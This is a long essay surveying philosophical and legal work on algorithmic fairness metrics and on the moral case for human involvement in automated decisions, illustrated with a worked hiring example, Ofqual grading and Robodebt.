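Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads in exact proportion to their labels. In A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads. In B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do. Each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the rooms don't have unequal base rates, the usual source of conflict in the impossibility results.

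| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that come true | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |

Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration. It is calibrated because anyone who gets a score of 0.75 has a 75% chance of heads. He concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. He adds in a footnote that if the predictor is perfectly fair, then violating these criteria does not make it even slightly unfair.

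His case for calibration is more modest. That calibration holds up in one example does not prove that fairness requires it, so he also argues that if the same score meant different probabilities in different groups, using it would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is enough, because fairness may also restrict what information goes into the score.

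The coin example extends to loans. Suppose borrowers are assigned at random to two rooms and scored by any calibrated predictor of loan default. Depending on who ends up in which room, the predictor can violate the same criteria, even though the rooms had no influence on anyone's score.

### Clear cases and close calls

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because B's coins are harder to predict: their labels of 0.6 and 0.4 are closer to the cut-off of 0.5 than labels of 0.75 and 0.125 are. Error rates average over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off. They therefore depend on how risk is spread within the group as well as on how the system treats people, which is known as the problem of infra-marginality.

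The employer's shortlist could have arisen in the same way. Suppose the system gave 300 members of A a score of 0.8 and the other 300 a score of 0.2, while in B it gave 80 people 0.8 and 320 people 0.05. If every score is accurate and everyone above 0.5 makes the shortlist, the results match the table of 1,000 applicants exactly, including the false positive rates of 20% and 5%, even though the employer used a single cut-off and the scores were equally reliable. B's rate is lower because so few of its members scored 0.8.

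People who press this objection would instead ask whether the least promising member of A on the shortlist is as likely to be qualified as the least promising member of B. Here the answer is yes. But an institution can pass that test and still discriminate. Fleisher cites Benjamin Eva's example of a bank that scores mortgage applicants only by postcode, to keep out Black applicants. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated, and the bank applies one cut-off to everybody. It still refuses a reliable Black borrower in a poor district, because it chose to ignore everything that would have distinguished that borrower from others there.

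Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether people's own judgments allow for such differences between groups. Their survey described a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one typical question, a model trained only on A was right 88% of the time, a model trained only on B was right 78% of the time, and there was three times as much data for A. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems from 1 to 7. One was right 88% of the time for both races, one 83% for both, and one 88% for A and 78% for B. The 28 questions varied the gap and the amount of data.

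When the separate models did equally well, or when the question gave no figures for them, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the models were ten points apart, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. Its lead over the compromise system was statistically significant, but the evidence that it beat the system that raised both races to the higher figure was weaker. When the race with the better results also had more training data, the differences between the ratings were no longer significant. Participants may have attributed the gap to the unequal amounts of data rather than to the difficulty of the task.

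This is weak evidence about the public. The researchers recruited people with some knowledge of machine learning, through a university department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists, and kept only 85 of the 380 who started. They also used accuracy as a stand-in for base rates because they expected base rates to confuse people. Oddly, participants on average rated raising Race B from 78% to 88% as less fair than leaving it at 78%, even though the change would help B without harming A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the figures they saw first. If so, the ratings reflect attachment to a starting point at least as much as considered views about justified differences.

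### Are people like coins?

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They object that each coin's label in Hedden's example gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a machine-learning system judges a person by what other people did. They argue that error-rate metrics are for predictions of the second kind. Fleisher answers by changing the example so that the coins come from factory runs. All coins in a run have the same bias, and each label is an estimate based on how other coins in that run have landed. The predictions decide who gets a scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The predictor now judges each coin by how others landed, and it still seems fair.

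That meets the objection as stated, but the example still leaves out history, such as people in room B having gone to worse schools because of their group. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone make history central, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. The coin predictor would pass this test because nobody could improve it. A hiring system might well fail if it performs badly for a disadvantaged group because the employer never collected enough data. One can therefore accept all of Hedden's argument about the coins and still object to many real gaps in accuracy.

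Other philosophers have tried to repair the metrics. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes comparing only people who are similar in every respect except their group. Equal predictive value and equalized odds can then both hold. Critics doubt that anyone can neatly separate group membership from the rest of a person's life. If schools and families steer girls away from mathematics, then matching men and women by whether they have a mathematics degree removes part of what it means to be a woman in that job market. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which can hold alongside equalized odds outside trivial cases.

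Calibration also has critics. Lily Hu argues that a score calibrated for men and women may not be calibrated for other groups they belong to, such as women over fifty. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for all possible groups. So we can only say that a score means the same thing across the groups we have checked.

Fleisher offers a counterexample in which a city must decide which houses to clear of lead paint, and Black homeowners are more likely to have it. Missing a house could poison a child, and the work is fairly cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A 10 then means a higher chance of lead for a Black homeowner than for a white one. This violates calibration, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

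Hedden could answer that the 10 is not really a prediction, because he separates predictions from decisions, and in this city a 10 is an instruction to send a crew. But that distinction is also unclear in rankings of people, since employers and lenders calculate scores to act on them. It is reasonable to expect estimates to be calibrated, but we can learn little from calibration about whether an employer then treated people fairly.

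### Error ratios as grounds for suspicion

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) builds her argument in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* on this difference between belief and action. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. What we should believe depends on the evidence, but what we should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

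Hellman thinks equal predictive value concerns belief. When a test is less accurate for one group, she still wants to know whether the mistakes help or hurt that group. An exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately might give them higher marks than they deserve, and men would then have little reason to complain.

To assess fair treatment, she divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate and asks whether this ratio is the same in each group. The ratio reflects how a decision maker weighs one mistake against the other. Suppose juries could convict white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but could convict Black defendants on a mere balance of probabilities. This would clearly be discrimination, and it would tend to produce unequal error ratios.

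Her invented parole figures show how far the ratios can diverge. A high-risk label is right about three quarters of the time for both Black and white prisoners. But the false positive rate is 59% for Black prisoners and 8% for white prisoners, while the false negative rates are 9% and 58% respectively. The ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is therefore about 6.5 for Black prisoners and 0.14 for white prisoners.

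Hellman accepts the infra-marginality objection that unequal ratios can result from different base rates even when the decision maker weighs mistakes the same for everyone. So she treats unequal ratios as a reason for suspicion and says they call for two inquiries.

One question is whether the data are accurate. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma used arrest figures for drunk driving to defend a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest a reckless young man but escort a reckless young woman home. The other question is where accurate differences come from. If prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it also makes them suffer again for a wrong that someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding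 injustice.

In the employer's case, the ratio is 1 in group A (20% divided by 20%) and 0.25 in group B (5% divided by 20%). Suppose this prompts the employer to check its records, and it finds that managers did underrate 40 people in B, all of them below the cut-off. In that case, the system rejected 56 of B's 120 qualified applicants, a false negative rate of 47%, compared with 20% in A. The shortlist seemed to pass equal opportunity only because the employer had used the managers' ratings to decide who counted as qualified.

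Hedden and Hellman disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hedden allows that violating a metric may be evidence of unfairness, and Hellman denies that it is proof. Fleisher applies the idea that a violation is evidence but not proof to every metric, including calibration. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, but a murderer can wear gloves or use someone else's knife. How much a metric tells us depends on what we would expect from a fair system in the same setting. With base rates of 50% and 20%, even a fair system would probably have unequal false positive rates, so the employer's gap is weak evidence that the scoring is unfair, though it is a strong reason to explain why the base rates differ.

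The coin example fits this reading too, since it has only 20 people in each room. If thousands of people went into the rooms at random, gaps as large as those in the table would almost never occur. When two real groups of that size show such gaps, chance is a poor explanation and there must be another cause, whether or not it is unjust.

### Levelling down

If a metric is evidence, an institution can tamper with it by changing the system until the figures match, without fixing the cause of the problem. Fleisher calls this news management. The worst version is levelling down, where an institution achieves parity by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone.

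Suppose the employer wants equal selection rates and gets them by cutting group A's shortlist from 300 people to 120. Both groups now have a selection rate of 20%, so demographic parity holds. If 80% of A's shortlist is still qualified, 96 qualified members of A get an interview instead of 240. So 144 qualified people lose their interviews, and 180 slots go unused. Group B still has 80 people on its shortlist, 64 of them qualified, so nobody in B gains anything. The change also breaks equal opportunity, because a qualified member of A now has a 32% chance of an interview, while a qualified member of B still has an 80% chance.

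*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) blames such results on strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is all that matters in distributing goods. It argues that researchers adopted this view by default when they made parity between groups the goal. A court using COMPAS could produce the same result by raising white defendants' risk scores to equalise false positive rates. More white defendants who would not have reoffended would go to jail, and no Black defendant would go free.

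Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, partly on the basis of such cases. Fleisher thinks these cases show only that forcing the rates to match can be the wrong response to a real warning. That seems right, since the original gap in jailing was worth noticing and would remain so even after someone had hidden it.

Moving places from one group to another differs from pure levelling down because somebody benefits. If the employer keeps its 380 interviews and gives more of them to B, people who care about both equality and welfare can argue about whether the gain is worth the loss. An employer with time for 380 interviews will usually hold 380, so pure levelling down is less likely in a ranking with a fixed number of places. The risk is greater in lending, medical diagnosis and bail, where nothing fixes the total in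 advance.

### What the metrics leave out

Narayanan co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* and describes the experience as an "exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges. He thinks the software's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to those people. In his view, fairness metrics are at best diagnostics, and nobody should treat them as constraints for a system to satisfy.

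Fairness metrics leave out validity, meaning whether the system predicts what it is supposed to predict. Suppose the employer replaced its software with a lottery and drew 380 names. On average, this would select 38% of the qualified and 38% of the unqualified applicants in every group. The lottery would therefore pass demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and fail only equal predictive value. But it would shortlist only about 144 qualified people, compared with the software's 304. A hiring tool can therefore pass a bias audit without being any good at choosing employees. Narayanan cites a test by journalists of Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews. It gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

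Comparing groups also does not settle whether the institution should be making this kind of decision at all. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be debatable whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not yet committed. The metrics also do not measure whether the procedure is fair. Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud and gave them no chance to appeal, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Even if the false accusations had been spread evenly across ethnic groups, the victims would still have been unable to appeal.

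In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Kasy (2024) adds that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision maker. In the applicant example, "qualified" means good at the work the employer wants done. Equal opportunity protects only the people the employer has reason to hire, no matter how badly others need a job. Kasy would rather study how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

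Another question is how strongly to intervene. In 2016, journalists mapped the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. A Black resident's chance of living in such an area was less than half that of a white resident. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates inequalities that come from segregation and unequal incomes. But he sees no technical answer to how much of that inequality Amazon should have to correct. Researchers could devise a metric to support almost any answer. He thinks the choice belongs to democratic politics, and warns that if advocates present redistribution as a neutral software fix, the public may turn against it once people see what it is.

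### What measurement has corrected

Still, measuring disparities has done some good, and Narayanan's own essay gives examples. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding it was biased by gender. Facebook introduced a system to reduce skew in who sees certain advertisements, although Narayanan cites a later outside evaluation that qualifies this example. Durham police changed their tool for sorting suspects because of concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

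Narayanan gives the fairness movement credit for these changes but considers the list short. In his view, they were possible because the fault lay in the software and fixing it did not require a political argument. Public scrutiny and actual or threatened legal action also played a part. Even so, the examples count against the strongest reading of his title. Bias is much easier to measure in one central system than in the scattered decisions of a hundred managers, and a published figure is hard for a company to dismiss. It would be a category error to take a good result as proof of fairness, but not to use a metric to find faults that people then repair.

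The repair can also happen outside the software. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A government could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, an employer might leave its scores alone and advertise more widely, or use a different cut-off for each group where the law allows. He admits this is often unrealistic, because a company that sells ranking software cannot reform the schools.

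The gap between selection rates of 50% and 20% gives the employer a reason to check its managers' ratings, the experience it asks for and the places where it advertises. If it finds nothing wrong, and B's lower base rate comes from worse schooling, equal selection rates would mean moving 72 interviews from A to B on the scores described earlier. About 58 qualified members of A would lose an interview, and about 4 qualified members of B would gain one. If managers had underrated 40 of B's rejected applicants, and the employer still could not tell which ones, about 13 qualified members of B would gain an interview. Checking the ratings first can therefore change the estimated trade-off. The metrics make it possible to calculate that trade-off, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

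## What are the moral reasons for keeping a human in the decision?

An argument for involving people in the decision has to specify what they should do. Reading every application, hearing appeals and setting the cut-off are different jobs, and a good reason for giving one of them to a person may not apply to the others. For example, few people would let the ranking software decide whether to move 72 interviews from group A to group B. But the employer could settle that at one meeting and then let the system sort all 1,000 applicants without anyone reading an application.

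In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq points out that people choose a system's goal, training data and design, so every machine decision is partly a human one. He argues that a right to a human decision therefore makes sense only if it means that a person steps in after the machine has classified somebody. *The right to human decision* (2026) separates three forms of the right: contesting a result before a human reviewer, opting for a human decision-maker instead, and barring machines from certain kinds of decision.

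Huq, a law professor in Chicago, tests the usual justifications for a right to a human decision on state decisions such as bail and welfare, and concludes that none supports a general right. He would prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision by a system that has sound training data and meets industry standards. This is broader than statistical calibration.

### Facts the data leave out

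Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one official looked into it. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story, and Huq treats it as perhaps the most powerful illustration of the worry about machine decisions. Taylor could have explained what was wrong with her record only to a person.

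Hiring must produce many such cases. A system may misread a certificate, mix up two people with the same name, or count a long illness as a lack of commitment. A recruiter can discover these mistakes by talking to the applicant.

Huq replies that one rescued applicant proves little, because the whole arrangement should be judged by how many mistakes it makes. Reviewers correct some errors and add others. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall. He also cites American federal sentencing. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

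He also rejects a narrower right of appeal, limited to people who just missed the cut-off. He expects appeals from the Catherine Taylors and also from "Elizabeth Taylors", whose claims the system correctly refused but who can persuade a reviewer to reverse the decision. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim.

The employer's figures show how appeals could make the shortlist worse. The system rejected 620 people, 76 of them qualified. Suppose they all appeal, and the reviewer accepts 80% of the qualified people and turns down 80% of the others. About 61 qualified people win their appeals, but so do about 109 unqualified ones. The employer has only 380 interviews, so 170 people have to leave the shortlist to make room. If it picks them at random, about 136 of them are qualified. The shortlist would then have about 75 fewer qualified people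 than before.

Checking a specific fact is a different task from judging everyone's ability afresh, as that reviewer does. Suppose the system rejected 20 of the 76 because it misread their certificates, and only those 20 appeal. A reviewer can compare a certificate with a database entry and will rarely make a mistake. Letting the 20 in would push out about 16 qualified people, so the shortlist would gain only four qualified people overall, but nobody would lose an interview because of a clerical error.

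Huq would rather repair the data than correct cases one by one, because individual corrections can keep a bad system going. Repairing the data is sound advice for future applicants, but it does not get Catherine Taylor a home. Correcting individual cases also helps with repairs, since developers can learn from successful appeals what to fix. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose faults in a system.

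Accuracy is therefore a good reason to have a person hear appeals and correct factual errors. It is a reason to involve a person in every decision only if people are more accurate than the machine, which may vary by task. This argument applies to shortlists as much as to prison sentences, and the stakes affect only how much effort is justified to avoid a mistake.

### A hearing and an explanation

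Many people want to be heard even if it doesn't change the outcome, and American courts speak of a tradition that everyone should have a day in court. Huq doubts that this desire can support a right to a human decision. Most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer, so he thinks the law mainly protects their choice of representative. Being heard can also be unpleasant, because an official with a long queue may judge you in a minute, discuss your failings in public and take a dislike to you. Some people would rather deal with a machine. Others hope that a person will show them mercy, but they have no right to it.

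A better argument is that people need someone who can explain a decision to them if they are to look after their own interests. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Without an explanation, a teacher cannot show that her score is mistaken, and her colleagues cannot tell what to do differently next year.

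Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) to introduce what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a set of abilities that let you put your interests to the people who make the rules, plan your life around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She thinks people have a strong claim to these abilities in any hierarchical institution they cannot reasonably avoid, including private firms that hand out things as important as jobs.

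Vredenburgh holds that a right limits decision-makers' discretion. It has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept. She argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions. Institutions would have to tell people which rules produce which results and what justifies those rules, and experts would explain, free of charge, the causes of results across the population.

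A rejected applicant might learn that five years' experience counted heavily, and why the employer thinks the job needs it. The applicant could then appeal if the system had overlooked their experience, or, if they lacked it, gain it or argue that the job does not need it.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, and that a general right would often be unnecessary, unworkable or badly aimed. They are sometimes clearly right. An applicant who lost out because of a faulty database mostly wants the fault fixed, and an independent audit may find it sooner than letters explaining individual decisions would. Huq adds that human decisions are about as opaque as machine ones, and that another piece of software may be the best tool for explaining a complicated model.

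Vredenburgh can accept much of this. Her argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque software, and she never claims that a person must make the decision. An employer could meet most of her demands by publishing its rules and sending out explanations automatically. But an explanation does little for a wronged applicant if nobody who can change the result will listen to the reply. Her argument therefore requires a person to hear appeals, and people who will defend the rules or change them.

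Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about human oversight usually centre on the professional who operates the system, but should also cover whether the person judged can question the decision. Even the most conscientious recruiter is no substitute for being able to question it, and an applicant who never learns why they were rejected cannot do so.

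How strongly this applies to hiring depends on how easily applicants can go elsewhere. They can usually avoid one employer with strange rules, but it is much harder to avoid a system that ranks candidates for many employers at once, as Jobindex does in Denmark. A portal of that size therefore owes applicants more of an explanation than a small firm does.

### Exceptions to the rule

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams. For each subject, schools estimated every pupil's grade and ranked the pupils. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used a model to assign grades by rank, fitting them to the school's results in previous years and adjusting for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, but in large classes the estimates had no effect on the final grades.

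Suppose two of a school's twenty chemistry pupils usually get an A, but five deserve one this year. Unless the adjustment accounts for the improvement, only the top two in the ranking get an A, however good the next three pupils' work is. After protests, the government withdrew the A-level grades within days of publishing them. Pupils then received their school's estimate, or the model's grade if that was higher.

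Teachers who knew the pupils had taken part in this process by ranking them. But the third-ranked chemist had no ready way to get someone to look at her own work after the model had run, and to decide that the results of older pupils should not count against her. This fits Huq's point about timing. It also shows why many people think a decision-maker must be free to make exceptions. Whoever writes a rule cannot foresee every case, so applying it without exception will sometimes treat a person as a mere instance of a type.

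Huq answers that generalising is not wrong in itself. Good human judgment also relies on it, and software can consider individual facts as well as statistics. He does accept one difference between statistical and individual evidence, which he illustrates with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, can be 90% confident that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have seen red if the screen had been red. Statistics about a group do not depend on what a particular member did. They are therefore a poor basis for blaming people, and punishment based on them will not deter anyone, since behaving well does not change the evidence. Huq sees no such problem with using statistics to predict.

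This helps explain the anger about the grades. People expect an exam grade to record what a pupil did, and the model replaced that record with a prediction. The distinction also matters when public agencies rank people to investigate for fraud. Such a prediction may be a reasonable way to decide whose file to open first. But if the agency treats a high score as proof, as happened to families in the Dutch welfare scandal, it is using a prediction to accuse people of something in their past. Someone has to examine a family's records before the agency accuses them of anything.

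A shortlist is openly a prediction, so applicants have a weaker complaint of this kind than the pupils had. Exceptions in a shortlist also do more harm to others, because there are 380 interviews and each exception takes one away from another applicant. An examiner can raise one pupil's grade without lowering another's, although grades lose their meaning if this happens often enough, and in 2020 the return to schools' estimates pushed results well above those of earlier years.

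A person who can make exceptions may make them for people they like. One safeguard is to have that person write down the reason in a form that would cover the next similar case. Exceptions then gradually improve the rule, much as Huq expects a loose standard to become a set of more detailed rules as it is applied to thousands of cases.

Human oversight requires someone with the authority to depart from the rule when an applicant or the system flags an unusual case, but that person need not read every file. It also requires people to imagine beforehand which pupils the model would serve badly. Anyone who did so could have identified the outstanding pupil at a school with poor past results before any grades were issued.

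### Bearing the moral weight

Most of these arguments would be much weaker if a machine never made a mistake and foresaw every exception. The philosopher Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something would still be missing. Her examples are judges who sentence defendants and doctors who decide on treatment. They already have a relationship with the person they are deciding about, and their role brings duties.

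One of those duties is recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. Susienka thinks that a decision about someone's liberty or life-saving treatment shows this respect only if a moral agent takes it on as their own, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Software can produce the same sentence as a judge, but it has no self-consciousness and shares none of our vulnerability, so she holds that it cannot bear the weight. An official who merely reads out the software's result does not bear it either.

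Susienka also worries about how delegating decisions affects the people who delegate them. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty in person has a reason to keep asking whether the law is too harsh. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she believes that citizens who stop making such decisions will come to feel less responsible for their society.

She overstates part of her argument when she writes that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. A patient who learns that nine in ten people survive an operation has learned something highly relevant to her own choice. The patient can also fairly ask her doctor to consider how she differs from those people.

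Huq's doubts about dignity are more serious, because plenty of human decisions show no recognition. He suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might find an impersonal system less humiliating than an official. Susienka can accept this, since a judge who decides a case in two minutes without looking up would also fail her standard. But it means that involving a person in the decision is not enough. She also doubts that letting reviewers override the machine would be enough, because they feel pressure to go along with it and may be blamed for a system they barely control.

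Recognition may also have a price in mistakes. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in such fields. Suppose a system wrongly jailed ten fewer people in every thousand than judges did. Those ten would pay for the recognition with their freedom, and they could reasonably say that they would rather go home. Susienka concedes that automation may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people whom the courts have treated with prejudice may prefer a machine. She wants the public to decide where to draw the line. (She lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although he argues against it.)

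Even with those concessions, her argument supports involving a person in each of the gravest decisions. Involving a person only on appeal would be too late, because someone would already have received a life sentence that no person had decided on. When a court imprisons someone, it seems right that a judge should have to make the decision, explain it and live with it. If a machine makes fewer mistakes, the judge has a reason to consult it, provided that judges who do so keep the gain in accuracy.

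The argument applies only weakly to hiring. A recruiter has no relationship with 1,000 applicants they have never met, and losing an interview is rarely comparable to losing one's liberty. Requiring the recruiter to read every application would not create much recognition either. It would take 33 hours at two minutes each, and few applicants would feel that anyone had truly seen them. Dismissal is closer to Susienka's cases, because an employee of ten years has a relationship with the firm, and a manager who leaves the decision to a score avoids a duty that was clearly theirs.

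### Someone to answer for the decision

When a ranking goes wrong, the recruiter can blame the software, the vendor can blame the employer's data, and the developers can say that nobody could have known what the system would learn. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for such situations. According to Susienka, in the usual cases it is unclear either who ought to answer for the result or what it could mean to hold the machine responsible.

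Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, argue that some functions of government must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop the idea by distinguishing being answerable from being accountable. Software can be answerable because people can log its outputs and inspect its logic. Only a person or an institution can be accountable, because accountability means bearing responsibility and facing removal or some other sanction.

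The non-delegable core covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these, Engin and colleagues want a human "constitutively present in the act of deciding", so supervising from a distance or checking results afterwards is not enough. They also describe a paradox in which human authority weakens as the technology improves, because a better system is harder to second-guess and more tempting to defer to.

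One example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The government gradually removed human review. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the decisions are human because people wrote the rules. They reply that this fails in exactly the cases the rules did not anticipate. The second is that a second AI system could oversee the original one. They reply that this lengthens the chain of oversight without ending it at a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a well-designed system may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this possibility, but say it would improve the decisions without establishing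 who is responsible for them.

That last reply shows that somebody must be accountable, but not that this person must be present at each decision. Engin and colleagues describe the older arrangement, in which a minister bore personal responsibility for every decision made under their authority. Officials made most of those decisions without the minister seeing them, and it matters to Engin and colleagues that officials are people. But parliament could hold someone to account because the minister controlled the department and could lose office. A named official who approved the ranking system, can switch it off and may lose their job over it could be held to account in the same way.

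Robodebt partly supports this reading. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, so the error was in the method itself. An official applying it by hand would have sent out the same false debts, but one who asked for payslips would have caught many of them. The scheme needed someone with the power and the duty to stop it at least as much as it needed a person to sign each notice. The demand for a person at every decision is most convincing where rules don't settle the case and the state uses force, and there it overlaps with the arguments about exceptions and dignity.

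Legitimacy also requires openness. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be widely able to know how governing power is used and to challenge it if necessary, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. If a named official cannot explain how the ranking works, people would have someone to blame, but the requirement of openness would still not be met.

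Another worry is that automation makes power easier to exercise. An agency that needs an official for every debt notice can send only so many. Huq accepts that this kind of friction is sometimes valuable, for instance if a human role slows the use of lethal drones, and that human discretion can help the law adapt. But he thinks an individual right to a human decision is a poor way to secure these benefits, because it depends on which people use it, and they are often the weaker party. A legislature could limit the number of notices directly.

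A private shortlist mostly falls outside the core, since Engin and colleagues accept that the idea does not apply to decisions that touch no fundamental right, involve no coercion and can be undone. But they also describe harms that build up over millions of decisions, none of which would qualify alone, and they call for continuous monitoring by an institution that can correct the pattern. Hiring could cause such harm. If most employers in a trade bought the same system, an applicant whom it underrated might never find work there. Neither the applicant nor a recruiter at one firm could see this happening.

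### A failed right

European data protection law contains a right to a human decision, but the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl has wondered whether it should exist. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), he examines the motives behind the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all counts. He told Oxford's Law Faculty, in *The algorithmic boss*, that having a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't work and doesn't necessarily protect people from bias or error.

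Huq denies that the moral reasons for human involvement justify a right to a human decision. Adams-Prassl instead finds that the right does not serve those reasons, which is no argument against the reasons themselves. He still wants the law to support human agency before, after and above the loop, with more ways for people to shape automated decisions and to contest them.

For the employer with 1,000 applicants, this would mean having people who choose the target and the cut-off and can defend both, people who hear appeals, and people who monitor the totals and can stop the system. The sound parts of the arguments about accuracy, explanation, exceptions and accountability mostly support these roles. An employer could require a recruiter to approve every result and still have nobody in any of them.

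Appeals against a ranking also need spare interview places for the people who succeed. If the employer has already promised all 380 interviews, the reviewer can correct a mistake only by withdrawing someone else's invitation, and will be reluctant to do that. The employer could instead hold back 20 places until it has heard the appeals and let the system fill the other 360. The 20 people at the bottom of the shortlist would no longer get a place automatically, but none of them would have an invitation withdrawn.

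## What is the case for leaving the ranking to the machine?

A right to a human decision does not help an applicant if the human decides worse than the software would have. The law professor Cary Coglianese bases his case for automation on this point in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He accepts Huq's conclusion that the moral arguments do not support a right to a human decision. He adds that if machines do better on the things that matter, that counts against any right to a worse decision by a human, and that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision instead.

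He also doubts that people will miss dealing with a human official. eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and customers who have used it are more inclined to come back than customers who never had a dispute. That is encouraging, but an employer with 1,000 applicants for 380 interviews has much less reason to keep the other 620 happy than eBay, which wants its customers to return.

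In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) treat human judgment as another kind of algorithm and ask which kind works better at a given task. They argue that public officials should automate only where the task suits machine learning and the system would demonstrably improve on the current process.

"Better" can refer to three comparisons, and arguments for automation often confuse them. The first is between the machine and a person working alone, and the second is between the machine and a person who sees its output and can overrule it. The third is between a carefully built machine and the one an employer can buy. A study of biased recruiters, for instance, shows that the unaided person sets a low standard, but it doesn't show whether a recruiter would improve on the software's list or whether the software on offer is any good.

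### What people do unaided

Researchers measure hiring discrimination with correspondence experiments, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ in a trait such as the name, and count the replies. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They sent each job four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

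The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women did equally well on average because the companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

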